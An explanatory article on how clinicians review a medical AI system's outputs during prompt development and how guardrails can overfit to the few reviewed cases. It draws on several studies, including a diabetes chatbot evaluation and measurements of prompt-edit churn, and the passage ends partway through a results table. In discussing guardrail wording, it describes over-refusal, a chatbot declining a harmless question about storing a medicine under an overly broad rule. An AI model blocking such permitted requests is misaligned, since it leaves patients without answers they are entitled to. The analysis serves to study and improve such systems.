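# Clinician review during prompt development and the risk of overfitting guardrails to a few reviewed outputs

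## What do clinicians do when they help write the instructions for a medical AI system?

Many medical AI systems consist of a general-purpose large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) and a page or two of written instructions. Hospitals and researchers use these systems to draft replies to patients' messages, summarise hospital stays and find facts in doctors' notes. The instructions are called the *system prompt*, and the model receives them before each patient's message or record. Some concern format or tone. Others are *guardrails*, which are instructions, rules or filters meant to stop unsafe or out-of-scope outputs. A typical guardrail is "Do not recommend a change of dose."

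Engineers seldom get such instructions right at the first attempt, and without medical training they often can't tell what is wrong. So the team shows some of the model's outputs to clinicians. The work runs in a loop:

1. The team drafts a prompt.
2. The model answers a number of cases, real or invented.
3. Clinicians read the answers and comment on them.
4. The team edits the prompt in the light of the comments.
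5. The model answers again under the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until someone decides to stop.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop in unusual detail, at the Ohio State University's medical centre. The system drafted replies to messages that patients had sent to their primary-care clinicians, six of whom volunteered to review the drafts. Analysts collected 400 recent messages sent to the six and chose 200 that varied in content, language and complexity. In each round, the clinicians read 30 to 200 draft replies in a spreadsheet that showed the patient's message beside each draft but nothing else from the patient's chart. They then met the analysts online to discuss tone, information and helpfulness, and the analysts revised the prompt. Over six months, general messages went through five rounds and clerical ones (paperwork,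 letters, medication requests and test results) went through four.

The loop has no set stopping point. The Ohio team stopped partly because the drafts no longer looked much different between rounds, and partly because time and resources were short. *Keeping Experts in the Loop* (Karayanni, Awwad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for classifying clinical notes in which the loop runs until the expert chooses to stop labelling. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes chatbot whose developers revised it on clinicians' feedback until its response style was acceptable for their study. In all three cases, the decision to stop was based on outputs that someone had just read.

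### What the team can change

A clinician's comment can lead to changes in several places, most obviously the wording of the system prompt. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) asked three family physicians to review questions that a model had written for patients to ask their doctors about laboratory results. After the first round, the team rewrote the prompt to cover only the 37 tests most relevant to older adults, focus on abnormal values, tie each question to the patient's diagnoses and medicines, require a sixth-grade reading level and limit the list to twenty questions.

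For the last round, He and colleagues also put questions from earlier rounds into the prompt, some that the physicians had rated highly and some that they had rated poorly. These are *few-shot examples*, sample inputs and outputs that the model should imitate or, if they were rated poorly, avoid. Karayanni and colleagues automated this step. Whenever the model's label for a note differed from the expert's, the software used that note as an example when it wrote the next version of the prompt.

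Clinicians can also edit the reference texts. Many systems search a library of guidelines and patient leaflets for passages closely related to the patient's question and insert them next to it, so replacing a leaflet can change the answers even if the instructions stay the same.

A guardrail can also sit outside the prompt, as a separate filter on the model's replies. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built one for mental-health chatbots. It extracts a list of facts from the patient's message and the chatbot's reply, applies fixed rules to those facts, and then passes the reply, adds a referral line or replaces it with a fallback message. Such a filter delays every reply. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners, none of them described as working in medicine. One had considered filters but put the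 guardrails in the system prompt instead, because of the delay and because a prompt allowed a quick response to new attacks.

Editing a prompt doesn't change the model itself. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and *fine-tuning* adjusts them by further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning takes data, computing power and time, whereas anyone who can write can edit a prompt in seconds, which is why most of Lee and Kahng's interviewees preferred editing prompts. However, Lee and Kahng describe developers who make small, ad hoc edits and spot-check each one against a few examples. Every edit to a system prompt applies to every case the system handles, including cases unrelated to the comment that led to it.

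### Three clinician roles

"Clinicians reviewed the system" can describe three quite different jobs.

Clinicians most often comment on the system's outputs. They read drafts and say what is wrong, and someone else decides what to do about it. In Ohio, analysts wrote most of the prompt. A physician might complain that a reply sounded cold but never see the sentence an analyst then added to make it warmer.

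Clinicians have much more control when they write the rules than when they only score a system's outputs. Lyu and colleagues object that in most earlier work clinicians only did the scoring, while developers decided which rules to enforce. For their own filter, the team drafted four safety checks from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology then corrected, defined and finalised them. One check requires any reply to a person in crisis to contain a recognised crisis resource. Another forbids the chatbot from giving a dose for a medicine it names.

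Clinicians grade a finished version at the end, when nobody will edit the prompt in response, so their ratings are evidence about the system. When clinicians comment during development, the team uses their ratings to make the next edit, so those ratings describe a version that the team is about to replace.

One person can do more than one of these jobs, and studies differ in how much they allow this. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, kept the roles separate. Six physicians and a data scientist spent six weeks refining a prompt for summaries of hospital stays, and the physicians tried it on patients they had recently treated. After residents had edited the summaries, eight other hospital physicians with no previous contact with the study gave the final ratings. In the Ohio study, only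 one of the two physicians who assessed the final drafts had taken part in the loop. The study by He and colleagues used the same three family physicians throughout.

### What clinicians notice

The case for the loop is strong because some errors take medical knowledge to spot. The physicians in the study by He and colleagues caught a question that wrongly linked insulin use to levels of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which a layperson might not have noticed. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, give a subtler example from psychiatric notes. A note may record that the patient "denies suicidal ideation" but also describe behaviour that suggests otherwise, and a model can give the denial too much weight. Saha and Edgcomb recommend that clinicians read both the false alarms and the missed cases, since an error can come from a vague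 prompt, a wrong label or an ambiguous note, and each needs a different remedy.

A draft reply can also be medically sound but misdescribe how a particular clinic handles a request. This happened often enough in Ohio that Lee and colleagues made inaccurate information about clinical workflow its own category. A general-purpose model doesn't have these details unless someone provides them in writing, and the clinic's staff are the people who know them.

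Clinicians may also discover their own criteria by reading outputs. Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, describe a team of one data scientist and six healthcare providers in San Francisco who wanted a model to find avoidable reasons for long hospital stays. The team first defined a reason as something that prolonged the stay by a minimum number of hours. Later versions of the instructions gave more detail about how several reasons interact. The model's reasoning became more systematic but still did not match the clinicians' ratings of the results. The team realised only after repeated discussion that the clinicians had been thinking about patient flow, the efficiency with which a patient moves through each separate part of the hospital's work. A questionnaire at the outset would probably not have revealed this.

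### Overfitting

Suppose a team builds a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. Clinicians read its answers to 20 questions and accept 16. One of the four bad answers goes to a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot approves the ibuprofen, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The team adds an instruction to advise against ibuprofen if a patient on warfarin asks about it, and to refer the patient to a pharmacist. It adds three similar instructions for the other bad answers, and now the clinicians accept all 20.

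Suppose also that other clinicians, who took no part in the editing, grade the chatbot on 100 different questions. They accept 80 answers before the change and 81 after. One of the remaining failures concerns a patient on apixaban who asks about naproxen. These drugs pose the same danger as the earlier ones, but neither appears in the new instruction.

The 20 answers are the *reviewed set*, the outputs that clinicians read while the team could still change the prompt or guardrail. The 100 questions are a *held-out test set*, hidden from everyone who changes the prompt and used only to evaluate the finished version. *Overfitting* means fitting a system to the particular cases used to develop it, so that it does better on them than on new ones. Here the failure rate fell from 20% to 0% on the reviewed set but only from 20% to 19% on the test set.

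*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) puts this in statistical notation. Let S be the finite set of cases used to tune a prompt p. The empirical risk R̂_S(p) is the prompt's average error on S, and the population risk R(p) is its expected error over all the cases it could be used on. Tuning lowers R̂_S(p), but future patients are exposed to R(p). In the example, R̂_S(p) is 0 and R(p), estimated from the held-out questions, is about 0.19. If the team had responded to the same clinicians' comment with an instruction about blood thinners and anti-inflammatory painkillers in general, both errors might have fallen.

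### Four ways review can mislead

**The wording is too narrow or too broad.** The warfarin instruction is too narrow. An instruction to send every question about blood thinners to a pharmacist would be too broad, because the chatbot would then turn away a patient who only wants to know what "anticoagulant" means. This is *over-refusal*, in which a system blocks or deflects a request it could safely have answered. Both instructions fix the answer that the clinician complained about, so rereading that answer doesn't reveal either problem. Even careful wording can fail to cover some cases. In the final prompt that Saha and Edgcomb used to detect suicidal thoughts and self-injury, one criterion allows a "no" only if the patient denies suicidal thoughts and the note describes no self-injury. Taken literally and alone, it would not allow a "no" for a note that never raises the subject. A model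 may well apply the criterion as intended, but the team has to test it on such notes to find out.

**Important kinds of case are missing.** A set of twenty or thirty outputs will often contain no example of a rare emergency, so clinicians have no chance to correct the system's answer to one. He and colleagues used the records of nine patients, all 69 or older. Those records suit a prompt about tests for older adults, but they would be a poor guide to how the prompt behaves with a pregnant woman of thirty. Using it for her would involve *distribution shift*, a difference in kind between the cases a system was developed on and those it is later used on. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, covers this under "data drift" in its glossary of AI terms, and lists differences between medical practices and changes in patient demographics and disease trends among the causes. Some teams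 deliberately choose unusual cases. The software of Karayanni and colleagues, for example, shows the expert the notes on which the model's confidence is lowest. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the share of correct answers among those notes is a poor estimate of the share among all notes.

**The prompt follows one reviewer's preferences.** Clinicians have opinions about how long and how warm an answer should be, and how soon it should send the patient to a doctor. If a single cardiologist reviews the drafts and likes every answer to end with advice to ring the clinic, the prompt will include that preference along with the cardiologist's medical knowledge, and an engineer has no easy way to separate the two. Few-shot examples can pass on preferences especially well because they show the model a whole answer, including its phrasing. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu,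 Liu and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, lists overfitting to the supplied examples among the technique's limitations. If the same cardiologist then grades the finished system, the grades will partly measure how well the team followed the cardiologist's preferences.

**The final evaluation reuses reviewed cases.** This is a form of *leakage*, the use of test cases, or information from them, during development. Leakage makes the evaluation less reliable, so it can hide the other three problems, even if it doesn't make the system worse. The 201 drafts in Lee and colleagues' final assessment came from the last two rounds in each category of message. The team could reuse patients' messages between rounds, so some of those drafts may have answered messages that had already shaped the prompt. This matters less for their aim, which was to describe the drafts' strengths and limitations,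 than it would for a claim about accuracy on new messages. In the last round of the study by He and colleagues, six of the nine patient profiles had appeared in the previous round, and three were new.

Teams can avoid this. Karayanni and colleagues left the notes used to refine the prompt out of their evaluation, and Vossler and colleagues set patients aside for the final test. Saha and Edgcomb developed their prompts on 100 synthetic notes per task, then stopped changing them and tested them on 200 others written by a different language model. A separate test set is not enough if the team keeps going back to it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes how repeatedly optimising a prompt against a fixed test set can lead to high scores on the test but poor results in use, with failures even on paraphrases of the test cases. Once a team has edited the prompt in response to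 failures in its test set, that set has become a reviewed set, and the next test needs new cases.

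## What did a diabetes chatbot study report about its clinician review?

Guo and colleagues revised a diabetes chatbot until clinicians found its style acceptable, then graded the finished system against senior doctors' own answers. They posted a preprint in April 2026. In July, the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published a revised version, *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026), which adds some details about how development and evaluation overlapped.

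### The chatbot and its guardrails

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes. The chatbot, GluMentor, explains the readings in plain language and answers questions that a patient might otherwise save for the clinic. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues wanted it to help patients understand their data and prepare for appointments, but not to recommend changes to treatment, such as a new medicine or a different dose.

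For each question, the model receives a summary of the patient's readings, a written profile, two graphs and the question. Ordinary code, not the model, calculates the figures in the summary. The preprint's sample patient is Steven, a 36-year-old graphic designer with type 1 diabetes. His readings come from a public research dataset, but his life story is invented. His glucose was in the recommended range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L 74.8% of the time, which meets the 70% target, but below the range 7.1% of the time, which misses the target of under 4%. The profile also covers his insulin pump, his weekday breakfasts and his dislike of counting carbohydrates.

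The system then searches a library of diabetes guidelines, patient leaflets and sample conversations between doctors and patients, stored in passages of about 500 characters, and adds the two closest matches to the prompt. It searches with only the words of the question, so two patients who ask the same thing get the same two passages, whatever their weight or treatment. For the journal version, the team compared 24 of the chatbot's answers with the top passage for each. The passage directly supported the answer in eight cases, gave general support in seven, and had little or no connection to it in nine.

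Guo and colleagues wrote two prompt templates. The opening template prompts the model for a first explanation of the readings, including three to five practical steps. The follow-up template prompts it to answer the patient's questions. Only the follow-up template has a slot for a question, so all the answers in the evaluation presumably came from it. It tells the model to address the patient's question first, connect the advice to the profile, give specific and realistic guidance, and keep a compassionate tone.

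The guardrails are sentences in these templates. The opening template includes "Do not prescribe medication changes or make definitive diagnoses from CGM data alone" (CGM is continuous glucose monitoring). The follow-up template forbids medication changes, insulin doses and firm diagnoses, except where the available information clearly supports them and "the system is designed for that purpose". The team didn't design GluMentor for that purpose, but the template doesn't include this information, so the model can't determine from the template whether the exception applies. Both templates also direct the model to refer worrying patterns or symptoms to a healthcare professional.

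### Two descriptions of one review

Guo and colleagues describe the clinician review twice. When describing the chatbot's design, they say that one clinical collaborator, a senior diabetologist and coauthor, read "selected example outputs" and commented on tone, clarity and clinical appropriateness, and that the team used these comments for the final refinement of the prompt. When describing safety, they say that "diabetes clinicians", in the plural, reviewed drafts repeatedly, and that the team revised the prompt and guardrails until the response style was acceptable.

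Both descriptions could be true if several clinicians read drafts over a longer period and the diabetologist commented at the end. The list of authors' contributions partly supports this, since it credits five clinician coauthors with feedback on the study's design, the system's development and the manuscript. However, it places the diabetologist's feedback in "early-stage system development", which seems inconsistent with a final refinement. The plural may also just be loose wording, and one person may have done nearly all the reviewing.

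Neither version of the paper gives the number of outputs the clinicians read, the number of rounds, or the changes that followed. The preprint mentions two rounds of review with the diabetologist, but those concerned the patient profiles. The Ohio team, by comparison, reported both the number of rounds and the range of drafts per round. The preprint's appendices contain the full text of both templates, but only one version of each, so readers can't tell whether the clinicians asked for the guardrail on medication changes, reworded it or found it already there. Guo and colleagues link to a code repository, which would help if it contains earlier versions of the prompt. Even a complete edit history wouldn't show which outputs prompted each change unless someone had recorded that.

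The stopping rule is also vague. Guo and colleagues mention an acceptable response style, but they give no threshold for accuracy or safety and don't say who made the decision.

It is also unclear which model wrote the drafts that the clinicians reviewed. The team generated all the final answers on 14 November 2025, after finalizing the prompts, cases, library and settings. In the journal version, they explain that they chose GPT-5.1 because they wanted the most advanced model available at that point, and that they changed nothing else. This suggests that the clinicians may have reviewed drafts from an older model, although elsewhere the team describes GPT-5.1 as one of the most advanced models available during development. If the model did change, some of the clinicians' corrections may have addressed tendencies that GPT-5.1 doesn't have, and nobody reviewed GPT-5.1's own tendencies before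 the evaluation.

### The evaluation

The team built 12 cases, nine of type 1 diabetes and three of type 2, from real glucose readings and invented profiles. They prepared a bank of 31 questions, such as "Am I going to need insulin soon?" and "My sensor keeps falling off, what can I do?", and paired each case with 12 of them.

Six senior diabetes clinicians from British hospitals each answered the questions for two cases, which gave 144 answers. The chatbot answered the same 144 questions once each. The team had received some of the clinicians' answers by the day it ran the chatbot but did not use them to generate the chatbot's answers.

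The same six clinicians then graded the answers without being told who or what had written them. Three clinicians graded each answer, and nobody graded their own. They scored six qualities from 1 to 5, marked any safety concern as minor or major, and guessed whether the author was a clinician or a language model. The average scores are below, with differences estimated by a statistical model that allows for variation between cases and between raters.

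| Quality | Chatbot | Clinicians | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 |
| Actionability (clear, feasible next steps) | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| **Overall** | **4.37** | **3.58** | **0.78** |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 0.69 to 0.87, so the chatbot's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot also led in all six subject areas, with its largest lead on questions about interpreting glucose readings (1.01) and its smallest on long-term goals (0.42). Raters often disagreed, particularly about accuracy, so the differences on single qualities are less certain than the overall one.

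The safety results were almost identical for the chatbot and the clinicians. Raters marked a major concern in 3 of 432 ratings of the chatbot's answers and 3 of 432 ratings of the clinicians' answers. They marked minor concerns in 40 ratings for the chatbot and 42 for the clinicians. Each answer received three ratings, so the three major concerns about the chatbot could involve anywhere from one to three answers. 144 answers are also too few to learn much from about rare dangers.

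### The comments about GLP-1 drugs

Raters could choose whether to explain a safety concern in writing, and only 23 of the 88 flagged ratings came with a comment. Twenty of those comments were about the chatbot's answers. Fifteen of the 23, including 13 about chatbot answers, were about whether the patient would qualify for a GLP-1 drug under National Health Service (NHS) rules on body mass index (BMI). GLP-1 drugs lower blood sugar and often weight. The remaining comments were about the dosing of another diabetes drug, answers that missed the question, and advice that the patient would struggle to follow.

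The 13 comments may cover fewer than 13 bad answers, because up to three raters could object to the same one. They are still the study's clearest sign of a weakness that the clinician review didn't fix. The rules are intricate, as *Tirzepatide for treating type 2 diabetes*, guidance from the NHS pharmacy service SPS, shows for one closely related drug. Patients qualify only if a combination of three other medicines has failed or is unsuitable. They normally also need a BMI of at least 35 and a medical or psychological problem associated with obesity. There are exceptions below 35, and the thresholds are usually 2.5 points lower for people from several ethnic backgrounds.

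In the journal version, Guo and colleagues list this kind of error, a mismatch with local prescribing or eligibility criteria, among the failures they considered during design, and they list clinician review among the safeguards against it. However, the follow-up template contains no eligibility rule. The library did include the type 2 diabetes guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England. But a patient who asks "Is my medication working?" mentions neither BMI nor any drug by name, so a search on the words of that question could easily miss the relevant passage.

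The guardrail may not have helped either. An answer that suggests asking the diabetes team about a GLP-1 drug doesn't prescribe anything, so it arguably complies with the instruction, but it may still mislead a patient who can't get the drug. Guo and colleagues don't identify the answers that drew the comments, so it's hard to know whether the model broke the guardrail or the guardrail was too narrow.

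The reviewed set may have lacked a relevant case, which would be a simpler problem than overfitting. The journal version mentions one pilot profile that the team used in development. If that patient had type 1 diabetes, like most of the 12, the reviewers had little reason to see an answer about GLP-1 drugs, which the NHS offers for type 2. The review would then have failed to fix the problem but not caused it. The authors interpret the comments as mainly about local policy, not errors in reading glucose data. That seems fair, although the distinction might not matter to a patient given false hope of getting a drug.

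The obvious correction, adding the BMI rule to the prompt, would also have needed checking almost at once. The last ratings came in by 15 February 2026, and NICE updated its guideline, *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015), on 18 February. NICE's *Update information* lists new and updated recommendations on GLP-1 drugs, and The Pharmaceutical Journal reported the update under the headline *NICE widens access to SGLT-2 inhibitors and GLP-1s* (2026). If a team had copied the old criteria into a guardrail, the chatbot could have wrongly discouraged patients.

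### Were the 12 cases new?

If the clinicians reviewed no outputs for the 12 cases during prompt development, the evaluation also tests whether their corrections generalise. The chatbot's good results would then suggest that they do, because a prompt that worked only on a few reviewed examples should have done worse. If some of the cases came up during development, the scores may be too high.

The preprint describes the drafts under review as "case-question pairs", which could easily mean pairs from the study's own cases. According to the journal version, the pilot profile that the team used during development isn't among the 12 cases, and the raters didn't grade any excerpts from development. At least the patients in the reviewed drafts were therefore probably different from those in the study's cases.

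The 144 pairs use only 31 questions, each appearing between two and eight times. The diabetologist had edited the question bank and added questions to it. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the draft outputs answered questions from the same bank. If they did, the 144 pairs may have combined new patients with questions already used in developing the prompt.

The cases are also not a strictly held-out test set, because the people who shaped the prompt knew them. The researcher who led the system's development drafted the patient profiles, and the diabetologist who commented on the outputs helped refine them. This is much less serious than tuning a prompt on the test answers, but the two could have unintentionally steered the prompt towards these 12 patients, and the profiles may lack kinds of patient that neither of them thought of.

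Some arithmetic helps to show how much reviewed cases could matter. Suppose the clinicians had in fact reviewed *k* of the 12 cases, and the chatbot scored a perfect 5 on every answer in them. Its average on the remaining cases would then be

(12 × 4.37 − 5*k*) / (12 − *k*).

With three reviewed cases, this gives 4.16, still far above the clinicians' average of 3.58. It drops below 3.58 only when *k* reaches 7. So a few reviewed cases could have inflated the score, but they couldn't account for the chatbot's whole lead.

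### The reviewer who became a rater

According to the journal version, the diabetologist who helped with the profiles and questions was later one of the six raters. The authors acknowledge that this could have introduced a bias towards a familiar structure, tone or clinical framing.

Hiding the source of each answer gave limited protection. When raters guessed the source, they were right 87.5% of the time. The authors changed "blinded" in the preprint's title to "source-masked" in the journal version. Someone who had already commented on the chatbot's drafts would have had an even better chance of recognising its style.

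One biased rater can't explain the result, though. Each rater graded half the cases, so the diabetologist contributed 72 of the 432 ratings of chatbot answers. If all 72 had been perfect 5s, the other five raters would still have given the chatbot an average of about 4.24. Even if the diabetologist had also given every clinician's answer the lowest score, the other raters would still have scored the chatbot about 0.15 points higher on average.

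This reassurance holds only if there was just one such rater. Guo and colleagues disclose that several coauthors graded answers, wrote the clinicians' answers or did both, and they credit five clinician coauthors with feedback on the system's development. They don't say how many of the five had read draft outputs. If most of the panel had helped shape the chatbot's style, the chatbot's high marks would be weaker evidence of what other clinicians would think.

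### Only the chatbot had an editor

Guo and colleagues asked the clinicians to write as they would to a patient in routine practice and suggested 150 to 250 words, but most seem to have ignored the suggested length. Their answers averaged 73 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot. In the team's analysis, length didn't explain the difference in overall scores. But reviewers had asked for changes such as a warmer tone or clearer next steps while the chatbot's prompt was being developed, and nobody gave the clinicians that kind of feedback on their drafts.

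The follow-up template also resembles the marking scheme. It asks for practical guidance, links to the patient's profile, plain language and compassion, and the raters scored actionability, personalisation, clarity and empathy. The journal version notes the imbalance and proposes that future studies give clinicians structured templates and the same reference materials. Until someone does this, the 0.78-point lead is that of an edited system over doctors who had no such editing, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the benefit of clinician review.

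The chatbot's lead in scores was about twice as large on empathy and actionability as on accuracy and guideline adherence, as one might expect if the clinicians' review mostly improved the tone. But GPT-5.1 might have produced the same pattern from the first draft of the prompt. Guo and colleagues didn't test an earlier version of the prompt, so the contribution of the clinicians' comments is unknown.

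The study also neither shows overfitting nor rules it out. The chatbot scored 4.37 on cases that were probably new, but there is no score for the drafts the clinicians reviewed. If the same raters would have given those drafts 4.4, the corrections carried over almost completely, but if they would have given 4.9, much of the improvement may have been limited to the examples the clinicians read.

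## How does correcting reviewed outputs change the outputs nobody reviewed?

The diabetes chatbot's raters commented most often on answers about drugs that a patient might not qualify for, but by then the team had finalized the prompt. If a clinician had raised the same objection during development, the team would have had to turn it into an instruction, and the wording of that instruction would have affected answers the clinician never saw.

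### One objection, three possible rules

This example is invented, including the drugs and the eligibility rules. A health service pays for drug A and drug B, both weekly injections for type 2 diabetes, if the patient's BMI is at least 35, or 32.5 for people from some ethnic backgrounds. A woman with a BMI of 31 asks a chatbot what else she could take to lower her glucose, and it suggests asking her clinic about drug A. A clinician reads the draft reply and comments, "She won't get that with a BMI of 31."

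The team could respond with any of these instructions:

- A narrow rule: "Do not suggest drug A to patients with a BMI below 35."
- A broad rule: "Do not discuss medicines that the patient is not already taking."
- A rule that states the reason: "Avoid giving patients false hope of a medicine they may not qualify for. Criteria differ between medicines and between patients, so if you suggest one, say that the clinic must check."

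Each of the three rules would fix the answer the clinician complained about, and she would probably accept the new draft each time. The table shows what would happen to three questions that nobody reviewed if the model followed each rule literally.

| Unreviewed question | Before the edit | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Rule with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a BMI of 30 and a threshold of 35 asks if drug B would suit him | Wrong: raises false hope | Wrong: no change | Right: declines to discuss drug B | Right: says the clinic must check |
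| A woman with a BMI of 33 and a threshold of 32.5 asks what else she could take | Right: suggests drug A | Wrong: leaves out a drug she could have | Wrong: leaves out a drug she could have | Right: suggests drug A and a check |
| A man asks if his wife's drug A belongs in the fridge | Right: answers | Right: answers | Wrong: declines to answer | Right: answers |

The narrow rule doesn't fix the mistake about drug B and creates a new one for the woman with the lower threshold. The broad rule prevents false hope but also blocks a harmless question about storage, which is over-refusal.

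The rule with a reason does best here, but it has drawbacks that these questions don't show. A model might attach the warning to every medicine it mentions, including ones anyone can buy in a shop. The patient also never gets a definite answer. If the health service had a single threshold with no exceptions, the narrow rule might be more useful, at least until the threshold changed.

### Standards that change during review

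The clinician in the example may not have thought about eligibility until she read that answer. People often work out what they want from a model by looking at what it produces. In 2024, researchers watched nine software practitioners use a tool for grading model outputs, and five changed their standards while using it. The researchers named this *criteria drift*.

The model's task in that study was to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Participants also wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

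Criteria drift is part of what makes review useful, as when the San Francisco team discovered that it cared about patient flow. But drift also ties the standards to the outputs reviewers happen to see. If no draft had mentioned a drug with eligibility rules, the clinician would have had little reason to form a view about eligibility, and the team might never have tested for it.

Standards can also loosen, as they did for the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule. This makes a rising acceptance rate hard to interpret. If clinicians accept 60% of the drafts in the first round and 90% in the fourth, the prompt may have improved, or the clinicians may have got used to how the model writes. A team could check which happened by mixing some first-round drafts into the last round and asking the clinicians to grade them again.

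### Counting what an edit fixes and breaks

An edit can turn a wrong output right, which is a *recovery*, or a right output wrong, which is a *regression*. *Churn* is the number of recoveries and regressions added together. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, define all three by comparing the same cases before and after an edit. Let c_i(p) be 1 if the output for case *i* is correct under prompt *p*, and 0 if it is wrong. When the team replaces prompt *p* with prompt *q*, the recoveries R and regressions G are

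R = {i : c_i(p) = 0 and c_i(q) = 1}

G = {i : c_i(p) = 1 and c_i(q) = 0}

and the two totals are

net change = |R| − |G|

churn = |R| + |G|.

Accuracy reflects only the net change. On the three unreviewed questions above, the narrow rule causes one regression and no recoveries, while the broad rule causes two regressions and one recovery. Both have a net change of −1, so they look equally harmful in a table of accuracy scores, but churn, which counts regressions and recoveries together, is 1 for the narrow rule and 3 for the broad rule.

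Mitra and Mahmud measured these quantities for an automatic prompt optimiser, a program that uses one language model to edit another's prompt. GPT-5 edited the prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. The five tasks, none of them clinical, covered hearsay law, exam questions in six subjects, instructions with exact format requirements, competition mathematics, and removing private details from requests.

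Each task had separate working, validation and test sets. GPT-5 received the model's answers to the 25 to 58 working examples, along with the correct answers, and could rewrite the prompt up to three times. After the first rewrite, the feedback also identified which answers the last edit had fixed or broken, both in the working set and in the validation set of 14 to 32 examples. In most runs, the program then kept the rewrite with the best validation score. The working and validation sets together represent the outputs a clinician has reviewed. The test set, with 30 to 66 examples per task or exam subject, did not influence the editing or the choice of prompt.

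Of the 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. Accuracy in those 17 rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation sets and 5.2 points on the test sets, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The results below combine the six exam subjects for each model.

| Task | Model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Test recoveries | Test regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
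| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Format instructions | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Format instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Private details | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
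| Exam questions | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |

Across the whole table, the new prompts fixed 101 test answers and broke 59. The contrast between the net change and the number of answers that changed was sharpest on the hearsay task. Each model's number of correct answers moved by only one out of 49, up for one model and down for the other, yet 13 answers changed for GPT-4.1 Mini and 17 for GPT-4o-mini.

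The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini began as a one-line instruction to decide whether a statement was hearsay. GPT-5 turned it into a six-step procedure, rather than a list of patches for particular examples, based on the legal principle that hearsay is an out-of-court statement whose value as evidence depends on its being true. Correct validation answers rose from 19 to 24 out of 25. Correct test answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49, because seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong. So a rule that states its reason, like the third one in the drug example, can still make correct answers wrong.

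Some edits also did damage that barely showed in the working set. GPT-5's first rewrite of the hearsay prompt for GPT-4o-mini lowered the working-set score from 18 to 17 out of 25, but the validation score fell from 17 to 11 out of 25. The rewrite corrected one validation answer and broke seven. The next rewrite corrected seven validation answers and broke none.

A few of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Mitra and Mahmud retested an unchanged prompt on 42 format instructions, one outcome changed, compared with ten for an edited prompt with the same model and task. This suggests that the edits caused most of the changes, although a single retest is limited evidence.

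Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether telling GPT-5 about the regressions helped. In five runs on the hearsay task, GPT-5 received a report of every answer that its last edit had fixed or broken, and in five others it didn't. An average of 3.1 working-set answers changed per round with the report, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both groups. Checking each edit against the reviewed outputs may therefore make edits less disruptive to those outputs without improving the system on new ones.

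An earlier experiment with the same task shows how much test accuracy can mislead when the test examples are also used as feedback. Using 30 training examples and 64 test examples, the optimiser raised test accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% when Mitra and Mahmud withheld the test examples from it. When they gave it the test examples as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%. A clinical team that corrects a set of drafts and then reports clinicians' approval of the same drafts is also testing on examples it used as feedback.

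### Two prompts with the same score

Even if a team sets some cases aside to choose between prompts, a small number may not be enough to tell a good edit from a useless one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gives an example with 24 cases. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One copy was told to look for faults in the claim, another to defend it, and the third to check its details as a subject expert. A fixed rule combined their verdicts.

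Ji used an optimiser to rewrite the instructions in different orders. One version ended up with new instructions for the fault-finder, and another with new instructions for the expert. Each got 16 of the 24 development cases right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out cases, the results were quite different:

| Version | Development cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 64 of 120 (53.33%) |
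| New fault-finder instructions | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 71 of 120 (59.17%) |
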